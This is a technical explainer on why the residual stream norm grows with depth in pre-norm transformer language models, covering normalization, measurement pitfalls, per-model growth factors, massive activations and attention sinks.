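# Residual stream norm growth in transformer language models and the interpretation of later layers

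## The residual stream and how layers read from it and write to it

In most transformer language models, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, whose norm grows from the first layer to the last. An output of a given norm therefore changes the stream proportionally less at later layers than at earlier ones.

A transformer language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two sublayers, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention sublayer has several heads that work in parallel and move information between token positions. The MLP is a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector at each position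 into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

Between the embedding and the output matrix, the model keeps one vector per token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the "residual stream", though many researchers call it the embedding at every depth. The paper describes the stream as a communication channel between all layers that does no processing of its own. A sublayer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and writes to it by adding a vector. Any vector that a head, a sublayer or a whole layer adds to the stream is a write. The stream has hundreds of coordinates in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Its norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates.

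### The pre-norm block

Most current language models use a design known as pre-norm, in which each sublayer reads a normalized copy of the stream and adds its output to the unnormalized original. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the computation in layer l as four steps, where hₗ is the stream that enters the layer:

aₗ = Attentionₗ(Norm(hₗ))

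ĥₗ = hₗ + aₗ

mₗ = MLPₗ(Norm(ĥₗ))

hₗ₊₁ = ĥₗ + mₗ

The attention sublayer reads normalized copies of the stream, at its own position and at the earlier ones, and produces the write aₗ. The model adds aₗ to the stream. The MLP then reads a normalized copy of the updated stream and produces mₗ, which the model adds in turn. Nothing else happens to the stream itself. If h₀ is the embedding and the model has n layers, substituting each line into the next gives

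hₙ = h₀ + (a₀ + m₀) + (a₁ + m₁) + … + (aₙ₋₁ + mₙ₋₁)

The final stream is the embedding plus what each sublayer writes to it. In a 96-layer model such as GPT-3, that is 193 terms. Elhage and colleagues show that the sum can be split further, because an attention sublayer's output equals the sum of what its heads would write on their own. The model normalizes hₙ once more before it applies the output matrix. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (Kamigaito, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends this sum to the logits, which have one term per module once the final normalization has fixed its scaling.

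The vector a sublayer adds to the residual stream stays there at full length, because nothing between layers scales it down. A later sublayer can remove it only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do this, which they call "memory management". For example, they found MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights. Where such cancellation is rare, we would expect the norm of the residual stream to rise, and Csordás and colleagues observed a rapid rise in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

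Elhage and colleagues attribute a "deeply linear structure" to the residual stream, but *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* questions what the stream is supposed to be linear in. The stream is a sum of writes, each with weight 1, but the writes depend on what is already in the stream. If someone adds a vector v at layer 10, every later sublayer reads a different input and computes a different write, so the stream at layer 20 does not equal its old value plus v or some simple function of v. A network with no residual connections is also "linear" in this sense, if the latest output has weight 1 and all earlier ones have weight 0. The objection seems right, and it suggests that the architecture alone is not enough to predict what an added vector will do many layers later. It does not affect the growth of the norm, which depends only on the fact that the model adds each write to the stream.

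### What normalization removes

Two normalization functions are in common use. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the older one, LayerNorm. For a vector x with d coordinates, let μ be the mean of the coordinates and σ their standard deviation. Then

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

where ⊙ stands for multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The gain γ and the bias β are learned vectors, with one entry for each coordinate and the same values for every token. Implementations usually put √(σ² + ε) in place of σ. The constant ε is tiny, and *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives 10⁻⁶ as a typical value; it keeps the division stable when σ is close to zero.

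Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that LayerNorm owes its success to the division and hardly at all to the subtraction of the mean. Their RMSNorm drops the subtraction:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/RMS(x), with RMS(x) = ‖x‖/√d

Here ‖x‖ is the norm of x. In their experiments, RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7 to 64 percent, depending on the model. It has since replaced LayerNorm in most language models. Leaving the bias aside, the two functions agree exactly when the coordinates of x have mean zero. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) uses this to rewrite any LayerNorm as an RMSNorm of the centred vector. So in a LayerNorm model, the length that matters is the length of the stream after subtracting its mean.

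The number that divides the stream, σ or RMS(x), is the normalization scale. It is proportional to the stream's length, and this has a consequence on which much of what follows depends. Double the stream, and the scale doubles too:

2x/RMS(2x) = 2x/(2 RMS(x)) = x/RMS(x)

Doubling the residual stream does not change the sublayer's input under RMSNorm, or under LayerNorm, where μ and σ both double. Before the gain is applied, the output of RMSNorm always has norm √d, so a stream of width 4,096 is rescaled to norm 64 whether its original norm was 10 or 10,000. The gain cannot restore the original norm because it consists of constants that do not depend on the stream. Li and Shen absorb the gain into the next weight matrix without changing the result.

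The identity is inexact only because of ε, and the error is normally very small. When ε is 10⁻⁶ and the coordinates have a standard deviation of 1, doubling the stream changes the normalized vector by less than one part in a million. The error is large only when the stream is nearly zero. At a standard deviation of 0.001, the normalized vector has 71 percent of the length it would have without ε, and doubling the stream raises this to 89 percent.

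If doubling the residual stream leaves a sublayer's input unchanged, the sublayer's write is also unchanged, but it is now half as large relative to the stream. Elhage and colleagues encountered this difficulty in their appendix on LayerNorm. Everything in LayerNorm except the division is a fixed operation that one can fold into the neighbouring weights. The division contributes a factor that varies by token and layer and reweights every path through that point in the network. They note that paths through different sets of layers are therefore no longer easy to compare.

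The original transformer of 2017 placed the normalization elsewhere. In its design, post-norm, the model first adds the write and then normalizes the sum, so that the normalized vector becomes the stream:

x ← LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x))

Post-norm resets the length of the residual stream at every sublayer, so growth cannot build up. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) explains why designers moved away from this design. At the start of training, a post-norm model has large expected gradients near its output, and it needs a warm-up phase with a very small learning rate. On a German-to-English translation task, the paper's post-norm model reached a BLEU score (a measure of translation quality) of about 34 with warm-up and 8.45 without it. Pre-norm models without warm-up did about as well as the post-norm baselines with warm-up, but pre-norm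 leaves the stream unnormalized.

### Why only ratios carry meaning

A norm of 500 is neither large nor small in itself, because one can multiply all the norms in a pre-norm model by any positive constant g without changing its predictions. Li and Shen write out the argument. Multiplying the embedding by g doesn't change what the first attention sublayer computes, because the sublayer normalizes its input. If its output matrix and any output bias are also multiplied by g, it writes g·a₀ instead of a₀, so the stream after the addition is g·(h₀ + a₀), the old stream times g. The same step works for the MLP and for every later layer up to hₙ, where the final normalization removes g. The logits are identical, apart from the effect of the normalization's ε. A model whose norm runs from 1 to 50 and another whose norm runs from 100 to 5,000 may thus be the same function in different units. Both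 norms grow by a factor of 50, which the rescaling doesn't change.

The constant g has to be the same for the embedding and every block. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that rescaling only one block's weights, or only the embedding, changes the size of block writes relative to the stream, so the model computes something different. Models that use the same matrix for embedding and output need extra care, because multiplying it by g also multiplies every logit by g, which makes the output probabilities more or less extreme. Dividing the gain and bias of the final normalization by g would correct this.

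*Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) shows that rescaling the stream by a different constant at each depth can remove the growth without changing the function the network computes. This works only if each block multiplies its whole output, including the part that comes straight from the previous block, by a suitable number. A plain pre-norm model has no place for such a multiplier, so the rescaled network has a different architecture. The two networks are mathematically equivalent, but rounding in the 16-bit format bf16 makes the rescaled stream drift by about 3 percent, so checking the equivalence numerically requires 32-bit arithmetic. *u-μP* (2024), a scheme for training networks whose activations start out near unit size, uses the same freedom to rescale. It divides the running sum at each layer by a fixed number that reflects the scales of all the branches so far. The final output does not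 change, since the last normalization ignores length.

This limits what a curve of norms against depth can show. A network with the extra multipliers could have a flat curve, on average over tokens, and still compute the same function as one whose curve rises fiftyfold. Even this kind of rescaling multiplies a block's write and the stream it joins by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ratio of their lengths or the angle by which the write turns the stream. These are the quantities to use when measuring how much a layer does.

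### Features, directions and a worked example

Length matters partly because interpreters are interested in the sizes of particular components of the stream. This interest comes from the linear representation hypothesis, a widely held view that a model represents a feature, such as the current sentence being in French, by a direction in the stream, and that the feature is more strongly present the further the stream extends in that direction. The hypothesis rests on empirical evidence and does not follow from the architecture. The directions need not line up with the coordinates, since one could rotate the stream, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. They also need not be perpendicular. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular, and a model that uses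 more features than dimensions is said to hold them in superposition. Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect superposition. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so at layer 25 of a 50-layer model the neurons in the layers before it outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one, and so do the neurons after it. Superposition causes interference, in which a write along one feature's direction also slightly shifts the readings of others.

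A later sublayer, however, reads a feature's size after normalization. A component of 5 in a stream of norm 50 has the same normalized size as a component of 50 in a stream of norm 500.

A two-dimensional example shows how the norm of the stream changes the effect of a write. Suppose the first coordinate represents everything already in the stream, the second represents a new feature, and a sublayer writes (0, 3). If the stream is (4, 0), the sum is (4, 3), so the norm grows from 4 to 5 and the direction turns by about 37 degrees. If the stream is (40, 0), the sum is (40, 3), so the norm grows from 40 to only about 40.1 and the direction turns by about 4 degrees. RMSNorm without gain then passes (1.13, 0.85) to the next sublayer in the first case and (1.41, 0.11) in the second, so the new feature is about an eighth as strong in the second case even though the write was the same.

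The direction of the write matters as well as its length. If the sublayer had written (3, 0), it would have lengthened either stream without turning it, and after normalization the next sublayer would have received the same input as with no write. To turn the long stream by the same 37 degrees as the short one, the sublayer has to write (0, 30), which is ten times as long.

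## How the norm is measured and what the curves look like

Measuring norm growth takes no training, only a run of the model over some text. The usual procedure has six steps.

1. Choose a set of texts, split them into tokens and run the model on them.
2. Record the stream at the same point in every layer, for example just after the MLP has added its write. With the embedding included, a model with n layers yields n + 1 vectors per token.
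3. Remove the padding (filler tokens that bring short texts up to a common length), and decide whether to keep the first token of each text.
4. Compute the norm of every remaining vector.
5. Take the mean or the median over tokens, layer by layer.
6. Plot the result against the layer number on a logarithmic axis, and divide each layer's value by the previous one to get the growth factors.

The logarithmic axis makes one shape easy to recognize. If every layer multiplies the norm by the same factor g, then

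‖hₗ‖ = ‖h₀‖ · gˡ, and so log ‖hₗ‖ = log ‖h₀‖ + l · log g

When the log of the norm is plotted against layer, exponential growth appears as a straight line with slope log g, where g is the growth factor per layer. The line bends upward if the growth factor rises with depth and flattens if it falls towards 1. The average growth factor over k layers is the kth root of the total growth across them.

In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) took 4,800 documents from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, cut or padded each to 1,024 tokens, and recorded the norm at every layer for about two million tokens. Csordás and colleagues used only 10 random examples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. That is enough to show that the norm grows severalfold, but not how much the curve varies between kinds of text.

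### Choices that change the curve

Some researchers plot the standard deviation of the stream's coordinates instead of its norm. For a vector with mean zero, the norm is √d times the standard deviation, where d is the model's width. In GPT-2 XL, which has width 1,600, this factor is 40. The factor cancels when calculating growth between layers, so it matters only when comparing the heights of curves from models of different widths.

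If the mean μ of the coordinates is not zero, the relation is

‖x‖² = d · (σ² + μ²)

and the norm includes the mean, which the standard deviation leaves out and LayerNorm subtracts. For LayerNorm models, TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, removes the mean by default. It subtracts the mean from all the weights that write to the stream, so the stream has mean zero at every layer and the predictions stay the same. Someone who measures the same model without this step may get a different curve. An RMSNorm model does not allow the step, since its sublayers do read the mean, and there the plain norm is the right quantity.

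The curve also depends on whether researchers record the stream before attention, between attention and the MLP, or after the MLP. Curves recorded at different points are offset from each other by half a layer or a whole layer. EleutherAI's Pythia models have no point between attention and the MLP, because the two process the same stream in parallel.

The last point of the curve may not show the norm of the residual stream itself. Many people get the stream from Hugging Face's Transformers library, which can return the hidden states of all layers as a list. For many models, the library applies the final normalization before it stores the last entry, which gives that entry a quite different norm. Liu and colleagues use this list and describe its last entry as the final hidden state before the output head, which could mean the state before or after the final normalization. The large change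 in norm that they report at the last layer may therefore come partly from that normalization. The curves of Csordás and colleagues avoid this problem because they plot the input to each layer, but they leave out the last layer's effect on the norm.

### Averaging over tokens

In many models the first token of a text has a far larger norm than the rest and follows its own curve. It distorts the mean more in shorter texts. If its norm is 100 times that of every other token, it raises the mean by a quarter in a text of 400 tokens, roughly the average length in Liu and colleagues' sample, but makes the mean about 11 times as large in a prompt of 10 tokens. The median doesn't change in either case. Liu and colleagues masked the padding but kept the first tokens, which is fairly harmless at their text lengths but would not be with short prompts.

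*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) measures an example of such distortion. It estimates an "effective depth" from each model's residual stream and compares it with a reference value. Under the default settings, the estimate for Gemma-3-12B, whose first token has an elevenfold norm at layer 7, was 17 percent above the reference. Every control moved it to between 27 and 42 percent below. One control left out the first token. Another normalized each token's vector, which was enough by itself to cause the shift. Effective depth differs from norm growth, but any average over raw stream vectors is open to the same error.

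The average growth factor also depends on whether the norms are averaged before or after taking ratios. If one token's norm goes from 10 to 20 and another's stays at 100, the mean norm rises from 55 to 60, a factor of 1.09, but the mean of the two tokens' growth factors is 1.5. The first method gives more weight to long vectors, while the second weights all tokens equally. Averaging the logarithms of the norms also weights tokens equally and gives a factor of 1.41, with the advantage that its growth factors multiply correctly from layer to layer.

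The norm of the mean vector measures only what all tokens share, so it can grow at a different rate from the mean of the norms. If two tokens have the stream vectors (3, 4) and (3, −4), each has norm 5, but their mean is (3, 0), with norm 3. If the next layer doubles the first coordinate of both, the mean of the norms rises from 5 to 7.2, a factor of 1.44, while the norm of the mean doubles from 3 to 6.

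Finally, total growth depends on where the measurement starts. Embeddings often have a small norm, so a curve that begins there can show a large jump in the first layer. *SiameseNorm* (2026) reports that a change to a pre-norm model raised the stream's initial magnitude from about 2 to about 45. The early part of the curve became flatter because the same writes are smaller relative to a longer starting vector, but the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, got worse by 0.4.

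### GPT-2 and other early models

Systematic measurements of these curves date from 2023 and cover GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's 48-layer model from 2019, in the most detail. The prompts were a few handwritten strings and dozens that GPT-4 generated to resemble GPT-2's training text. The averages exclude position 0, where the software places an end-of-text token.

In GPT-2 XL the growth factors start high and drop within a few layers. From layer 5 to layer 41 they stay near 1.045. This looks like a small number, but over 36 layers it compounds to

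1.045³⁶ ≈ 4.9

At this rate the norm doubles about every 16 layers, rising from about 30 to more than 200 over the whole model. Measurements after attention and after the MLP fall on nearly the same straight line. The curves for individual tokens are also nearly straight, which a straight average over tokens would not guarantee. In the prompt "MATS is really cool", the norms of all the ordinary tokens grow at similar rates.

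In the 12-layer GPT-2 small, by contrast, the residual stream grows faster than exponentially. Its standard deviation rises about eightfold, from about 2 after the first layer to nearly 16 after the last, and the curve bends upward even on a logarithmic axis. DistilGPT2, a still smaller model, shows the same bend.

The norm in GPT-2 small grows by an average factor of about 1.21 per layer over those 11 steps, compared with 1.045 in GPT-2 XL. But one layer of GPT-2 small is a twelfth of the model, and a twelfth of GPT-2 XL is four layers, over which a factor of 1.045 per layer compounds to 1.19. Relative to depth, the norm therefore grows at about the same average rate in both models.

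Among other model families from the same period, Meta's OPT models have curves with long straight stretches, like GPT-2 XL's. The curves for EleutherAI's GPT-Neo and Pythia models vary more, and in some of these models the norm falls in the later layers. The norm can fall only if a layer adds a vector that points partly against the residual stream.

### Newer models

The most recent growth figures come from *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026), which treats the stream as a dynamical system with depth as time. On Wikipedia passages, the norm grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Google's Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base "across the analysed range". The paper also gives growth factors per layer. The table lists these beside the earlier figures.

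| Model | Layers | Total growth | Growth factor per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 5 to 41 | 4.9 | 1.045 |
| GPT-2 small | first to last | about 8 | 1.21 on average, rising |
| GPT-2 small, Dhor and Chen | analysed range | 4.3 | 1.111 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Dhor and Chen | analysed range | 1.5 | 1.077 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, Dhor and Chen | analysed range | 4.4 | 1.326 |

The last two columns of Dhor and Chen's rows cannot describe the same stretch of layers. Their protocol uses three depths, at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through the model. From the first depth to the last, a factor of 1.326 per layer would multiply the norm of Qwen3-8B-Base by about 160. The same calculation for GPT-2 small gives a factor of only 1.9, less than half the reported total. The figures still disagree if the calculation covers the whole depth of the model. The per-layer factors probably describe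 a single step at one of the analysed layers. If so, the norm of Qwen3-8B-Base grows steeply at that layer, and the factor of 1.326 should not be extrapolated to other layers.

The range of layers measured may also explain why GPT-2 small has two totals for norm growth, 8 and 4.3. Its growth factors are highest near the end, so a range that stops early leaves out the steepest growth.

Dhor and Chen use the per-layer growth factors to test their method. At each analysed layer, they fit a linear map that predicts a set of functions of the next layer's stream from the same functions of the current one. An eigenvalue above 1 means that the map enlarges some combination of these functions. When the set includes the logarithm of the norm, the largest eigenvalue is 1.137 for GPT-2 small, 1.107 for Gemma-2-2B and 1.291 for Qwen3-8B-Base. All three are within 3 percent of the measured growth factors.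 Because a factor of 1 means no growth, the agreement is weaker when only the excess over 1 is compared. The fitted growth is then 23 percent too high for GPT-2 small, 39 percent too high for Gemma-2-2B and 11 percent too low for Qwen3-8B-Base. It is also unclear why the eigenvalue should equal the growth factor g, since constant growth adds log g to the logarithm of the norm at each layer rather than multiplying it by g. These problems do not affect the growth factors themselves, which were measured directly.

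Liu and colleagues found a different profile in the 24-layer Pythia-410m, where the first and last layers change the norm a lot and the layers between them change it little. They report qualitatively similar results for other Pythia sizes, Qwen-2.5 and OPT, although OPT differs from the pattern in some other ways.

A nearly flat middle is consistent with slow, steady exponential growth. If each layer increases the norm by 3 percent, 22 layers almost double it. On a linear axis, a large jump at either end compresses the rest of the curve, so a middle that doubles can look flat. This may be why OPT appears among the steadily growing models in the 2023 curves and among those with a nearly flat middle here.

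The evidence for larger models is mostly graphical. Csordás and colleagues plot the norm for Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and for three sizes of Qwen 3, but they give no growth factors, so adding these models to the table would require reading values off the plots.

### Models that normalize the output of each sublayer

Gemma-2-2B stands out in the table for its small growth, and it is also the only model there that normalizes what a sublayer writes. *Peri-LN* (2025), a study of this design, names Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, as two open examples. The OLMo 2 report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), gives the attention step as

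h = x + RMSNorm(Attention(x))

where x is the stream that enters the layer. Here the normalization has moved from the input of the sublayer to its output, whereas Gemma 2 normalizes both. The difference matters for reading the curve. A sublayer in OLMo 2 receives the stream at its full length, so the argument that sublayers cannot notice a doubling of the stream does not carry over to it.

Output normalization sets the length of each write to √d before the gain is applied. If the gains were equally large in all layers, every write would have roughly the same length, and the norm could grow at most in proportion to the number of writes. If the writes were also perpendicular to one another and to the embedding, the norm would grow more slowly, roughly as the square root of their number. But the gains are learned and can be larger at later layers, so the norm can still grow. *SiameseNorm*, which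 sorts designs by how the stream's magnitude changes with depth, places Peri-LN in the pre-norm family.

The figure of 1.5 for Gemma-2-2B is consistent with this slower growth, but it is weak evidence that output normalization is the cause. Gemma models also multiply the embedding by √d before the first layer, so their residual stream starts with a large norm. *SiameseNorm* showed experimentally that a larger initial norm flattens the early part of the curve on its own. Separating the two effects would require training models that differ only in output normalization or only in embedding scaling.

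### How far "exponential" is the right word

The norm grows exponentially in some models over some of their layers, but a rising curve is not enough to establish this. A stream that starts with norm 10 and gains 5 at every layer has norm 130 after 24 layers, which is 13 times the initial value. Its growth factor falls from 1.5 at the first layer to 1.04 at the last, whereas exponential growth to the same total would have a factor of 1.11 at every layer. Because the total growth is the same in both cases, a plot of growth factor against depth is a better way to distinguish them.

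GPT-2 XL passes this test from layer 5 to layer 41, where the factor is roughly constant. GPT-2 small fails because its factors rise, and the EleutherAI models whose norm falls in late layers fail because their factors fall. The test tells us little about Gemma-2-2B, since its norm grows by half over the range, and a straight line and an exponential curve nearly coincide over that much growth.

The curve's shape can also change during training. According to *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), the norm can grow roughly linearly with the number of layers early in training, when the layers' outputs point in about the same direction as the original embedding. A curve measured at one checkpoint may therefore differ in shape from the curve at an earlier one.

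Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, write that norms often grow by several orders of magnitude between the embedding and the final layers. Every total in the table shows less than tenfold growth, though most leave out the first layers, where growth can be steep. As part of their evidence, Srivastava and Kanan cite massive activations, which exceed the mean by more than 3,000 times. These are extreme values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, so they do not show how fast the norm of an ordinary token grows. Their own survey of 16 open models measures the gains of the normalization layers, not the norm of the stream, so it does not test the claim directly. Some models do reach very large norms. In *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, standard models reached norms up to 120 times those of the paper's modified versions, but that figure compares two designs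 and does not measure growth from the first layer of one model to its last.

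## Tokens with extreme norms

In GPT-2 XL, the norm of the end-of-text token at position 0 rises steeply in the first few layers, far above that of any other token, so this token can strongly distort an average. Its norm then stays roughly level for most of the model and drops near the end. Its growth factor is very large at first and below 1 after layer 35, where the norms of ordinary tokens are still growing. Padding tokens have norm curves of the same shape.

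The 2023 study that measured these curves suggests a possible explanation for the drop. To cancel an earlier write, a layer must match its length, but the normalized copy the layer reads doesn't show that length. At most positions the length depends on the text. The end-of-text token at position 0 can attend only to itself, so its stream is the same in every prompt, and training can build the right length into the weights. This would explain how late layers can reduce the norm, but not why early layers raise it.

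### Massive activations

In many models, most of the norm of an extreme-norm token comes from massive activations, which are very large values in a few coordinates. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the name in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* and found some that were 100,000 times larger than other values. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear in two coordinates, 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly change with the input, so they act like a constant bias term.

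Under the 2024 definition, a value is massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median magnitude in the stream. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) drops these thresholds because the same pattern appears at lower values in small models, and follows the largest coordinate instead.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced the values through Llama and Qwen models and found that one or two early sublayers add them and a few late ones remove them. The table lists five of these models, with sublayer numbers converted to layer numbers.

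| Model | Layers | Extreme values added in | Removed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4 and 5 | 27 and 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5 | 45 to 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

The values stay in the stream between these layers, and the middle layers typically write values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates, which produces the plateau. The late layers then write values of about the same size as the original ones, with the opposite sign.

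Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also place the start of massive activations at layer 7 in Qwen3-8B and layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B. They report that massive activations appear again at the first token in the last two layers, but don't explain why. This may be the removal itself, since cancelling a huge value requires an equally large write.

Shi and colleagues place the start at layer 6 in Llama 3.1 8B, but Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, place it at layer 2 in a DeepSeek model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B. The teams may disagree because they use different criteria, one looking for a jump of several hundred times over the previous layer and the other for an MLP output above 100. The gap of four layers is too large to be explained by different ways of numbering layers.

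### How an MLP produces them

The MLPs in these models compute

MLP(x) = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

where x is the normalized stream. The matrices W_gate and W_up each turn x into a list of numbers, and the MLP multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. If x has a large component in a direction that both matrices read strongly, both factors grow in proportion to that component, and their product grows with its square. A component three times as large gives an output nine times as large.

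In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that nearly the same direction triggers all the extreme coordinates, which is why they appear together and in fixed proportions. Their derivation assumes that SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged for these tokens. Mao and colleagues tested this assumption in six models and found it roughly true only in Llama 2 7B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, SiLU reduced its input to 16 percent of its original length and changed its direction almost completely.

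Their own account relies on a single coordinate of the MLP's input. In LLaMA-3.2-1B this is coordinate 894, which has a value of 8.8 at the first token in their example, while every other coordinate is below 2 in magnitude. The MLP turns this input into values of around 400. To test whether the coordinate is enough, they fed the MLP random vectors. Moving a vector's largest entry to coordinate 894 produced massive activations, but moving it to coordinate 0 or 1742 did not. The two accounts differ on SiLU, but in both the output grows with the square of the trigger.

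Normalization also contributes. Shi and colleagues found that the MLP at layer 7 of Qwen3-4B receives a much longer vector for the first token than for the others. RMSNorm without gain would give all tokens' vectors the same length, so the difference must come from the gain, which is large in the coordinates where the first token is large. When they removed this normalization, the massive activation became much smaller but did not disappear. When they removed the MLP instead, large values still appeared in the middle layers and then faded. Other layers must therefore be able to produce part of the effect, which fits poorly with the paper's title.

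The first token reliably reaches the trigger because it can attend only to itself. Every head puts all its weight on that position, so the attention sublayer applies the same linear map to the first token in every prompt. In the early layers, this map turns the stream towards the trigger direction. Sun and colleagues (2026) placed each vocabulary item at position 0 and found massive activations for more than 98 percent of them in all seven models. Most of the exceptions are rare characters whose embeddings barely changed during training. Full stops and line breaks reach the trigger for a similar reason, because in early layers many heads at these tokens attend mostly to the token itself.

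Mistral-7B is an exception. According to *House of Cards* (2024), its massive activations appear at the first delimiter rather than the first token. If the text begins with a beginning-of-sequence token, they appear at that token instead.

### Attention sinks

The tokens with massive activations are usually also attention sinks, which are tokens that receive most of the attention from many heads although they carry little information. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant.

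Normalization links the two phenomena. In a stream of width 4,096 where one coordinate is 1,000 and all the others are 1, RMSNorm without gain turns the large coordinate into about 64 and the others into about 0.06. This almost erases whatever distinguished the token from others, so the next sublayer receives nearly the same vector for every token with a massive activation. Attention heads can then learn to match this vector when no other token is relevant.

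This also extends the 2023 guess to models without a fixed start token. Qwen3-4B has no such token, but Shi and colleagues found that after layer 7 the first token's residual stream had nearly the same norm and direction for different inputs. Its norm is therefore predictable, and late layers can cancel it.

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) also shows that the first token's norm and the attention it receives both jump at around layer 2 in Llama-2-7B. Mao and colleagues provide stronger evidence by overwriting coordinate 894 at the first token of ten sentences. When the new value was negative enough, the massive activations disappeared, and the average share of attention on the first token in the next layer fell from 0.89 to about 0.46.

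Part of the remaining 0.46 is unavoidable because early tokens can attend to only a few positions, and the first can attend only to itself. In a ten-token sentence, heads that spread their attention evenly over the available positions would give the first token 29 percent of their attention on average.

Massive activations are not necessary for sinks, however. Sun and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. In the standard model, the largest activation was 3,818 and the sink ratio, a measure of how common sinks are, was 46.0 percent. Adding an extra normalization of each sublayer's output cut the largest activation to 520, but the sink ratio fell only to 44.7 percent. So sinks can form through massive activations in a pre-norm model, but they form in another way in a model with a different design.

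### How they develop during training

McClendon and colleagues tracked massive activations during training in a 51-million-parameter model of their own and in public checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The affected coordinates depend on the random seed. Three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in seed shared none of their three largest coordinates at the sink token, which were 357, 130 and 966 in one run, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the last.

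Which coordinates become largest is settled early in a training run. In the default Pythia-410m, the same three of the model's 1,024 coordinates were the largest from about step 4,000 of 143,000 until the end of training. Their share of the token's squared norm kept rising, from 0.55 at step 16,000 to 0.99 at the end, as most of the other large coordinates shrank.

Weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step, limits the size of these values. In the 51-million-parameter model, the largest value peaked at a level roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the decay strength, so quadrupling the decay would roughly halve the peak. Without decay, the largest value did not peak during the observed training.

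McClendon and colleagues also examine a possible reason why training makes the norm so large. Many later tokens attend to the sink, and during training gradients flow back to it from each of them. Normalization divides these gradients by the normalization scale, so they are smaller when the sink's residual stream has a larger norm. When they set individual large coordinates to zero, the gradient changed roughly as expected from this division. This confirms that a large norm damps the gradient, but it doesn't show that the damping is why the norm grows.

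### What they do to averages and similarities

One such token in a hundred can change the shape of a norm curve. Suppose the norms of 99 ordinary tokens stay at 50 in the early layers and grow to 200 by the late ones. The first token's norm also starts at 50 and ends at 200, but is 10,000 in between.

| Depth | Ordinary tokens | First token | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
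| After the jump | 50 | 10,000 | 149.5 | 50 |
| Before the drop | 200 | 10,000 | 298 | 200 |
| After the drop | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The mean norm triples at a layer where the norms of ordinary tokens don't grow. It then only doubles while their norms grow fourfold, and it falls at the end although none of their norms shrink. The median norm tracks the ordinary tokens correctly at every depth. The first token's norm can be plotted as a separate curve.

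Cosine similarity, the usual measure of whether two vectors point the same way, has a related problem. Take two vectors with 1,000 coordinates. Both have the value 100 in the same two coordinates and 1 or −1 in the other 998, arranged so that these parts are perpendicular. The two large coordinates contribute 20,000 to the dot product and the rest contribute nothing. Each squared norm is 20,998, so the cosine similarity is

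20,000 / 20,998 ≈ 0.95

Without the two large coordinates, the similarity would be 0. One should therefore check how much of each squared norm comes from the largest coordinates before interpreting a high similarity, and repeat the calculation without them. One has to identify these coordinates separately for each model, since even a different seed changes them.

Deleting coordinates inside the model hurts its performance, whereas leaving them out of a calculation is harmless. Shi and colleagues zeroed the largest coordinates of the first token in the attention inputs of a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B. Its accuracy on ARC-C, a set of mostly four-option science questions, fell from 86.7 to 29.1 percent, close to chance. Zeroing randomly chosen coordinates instead lowered it to 57.5 percent.

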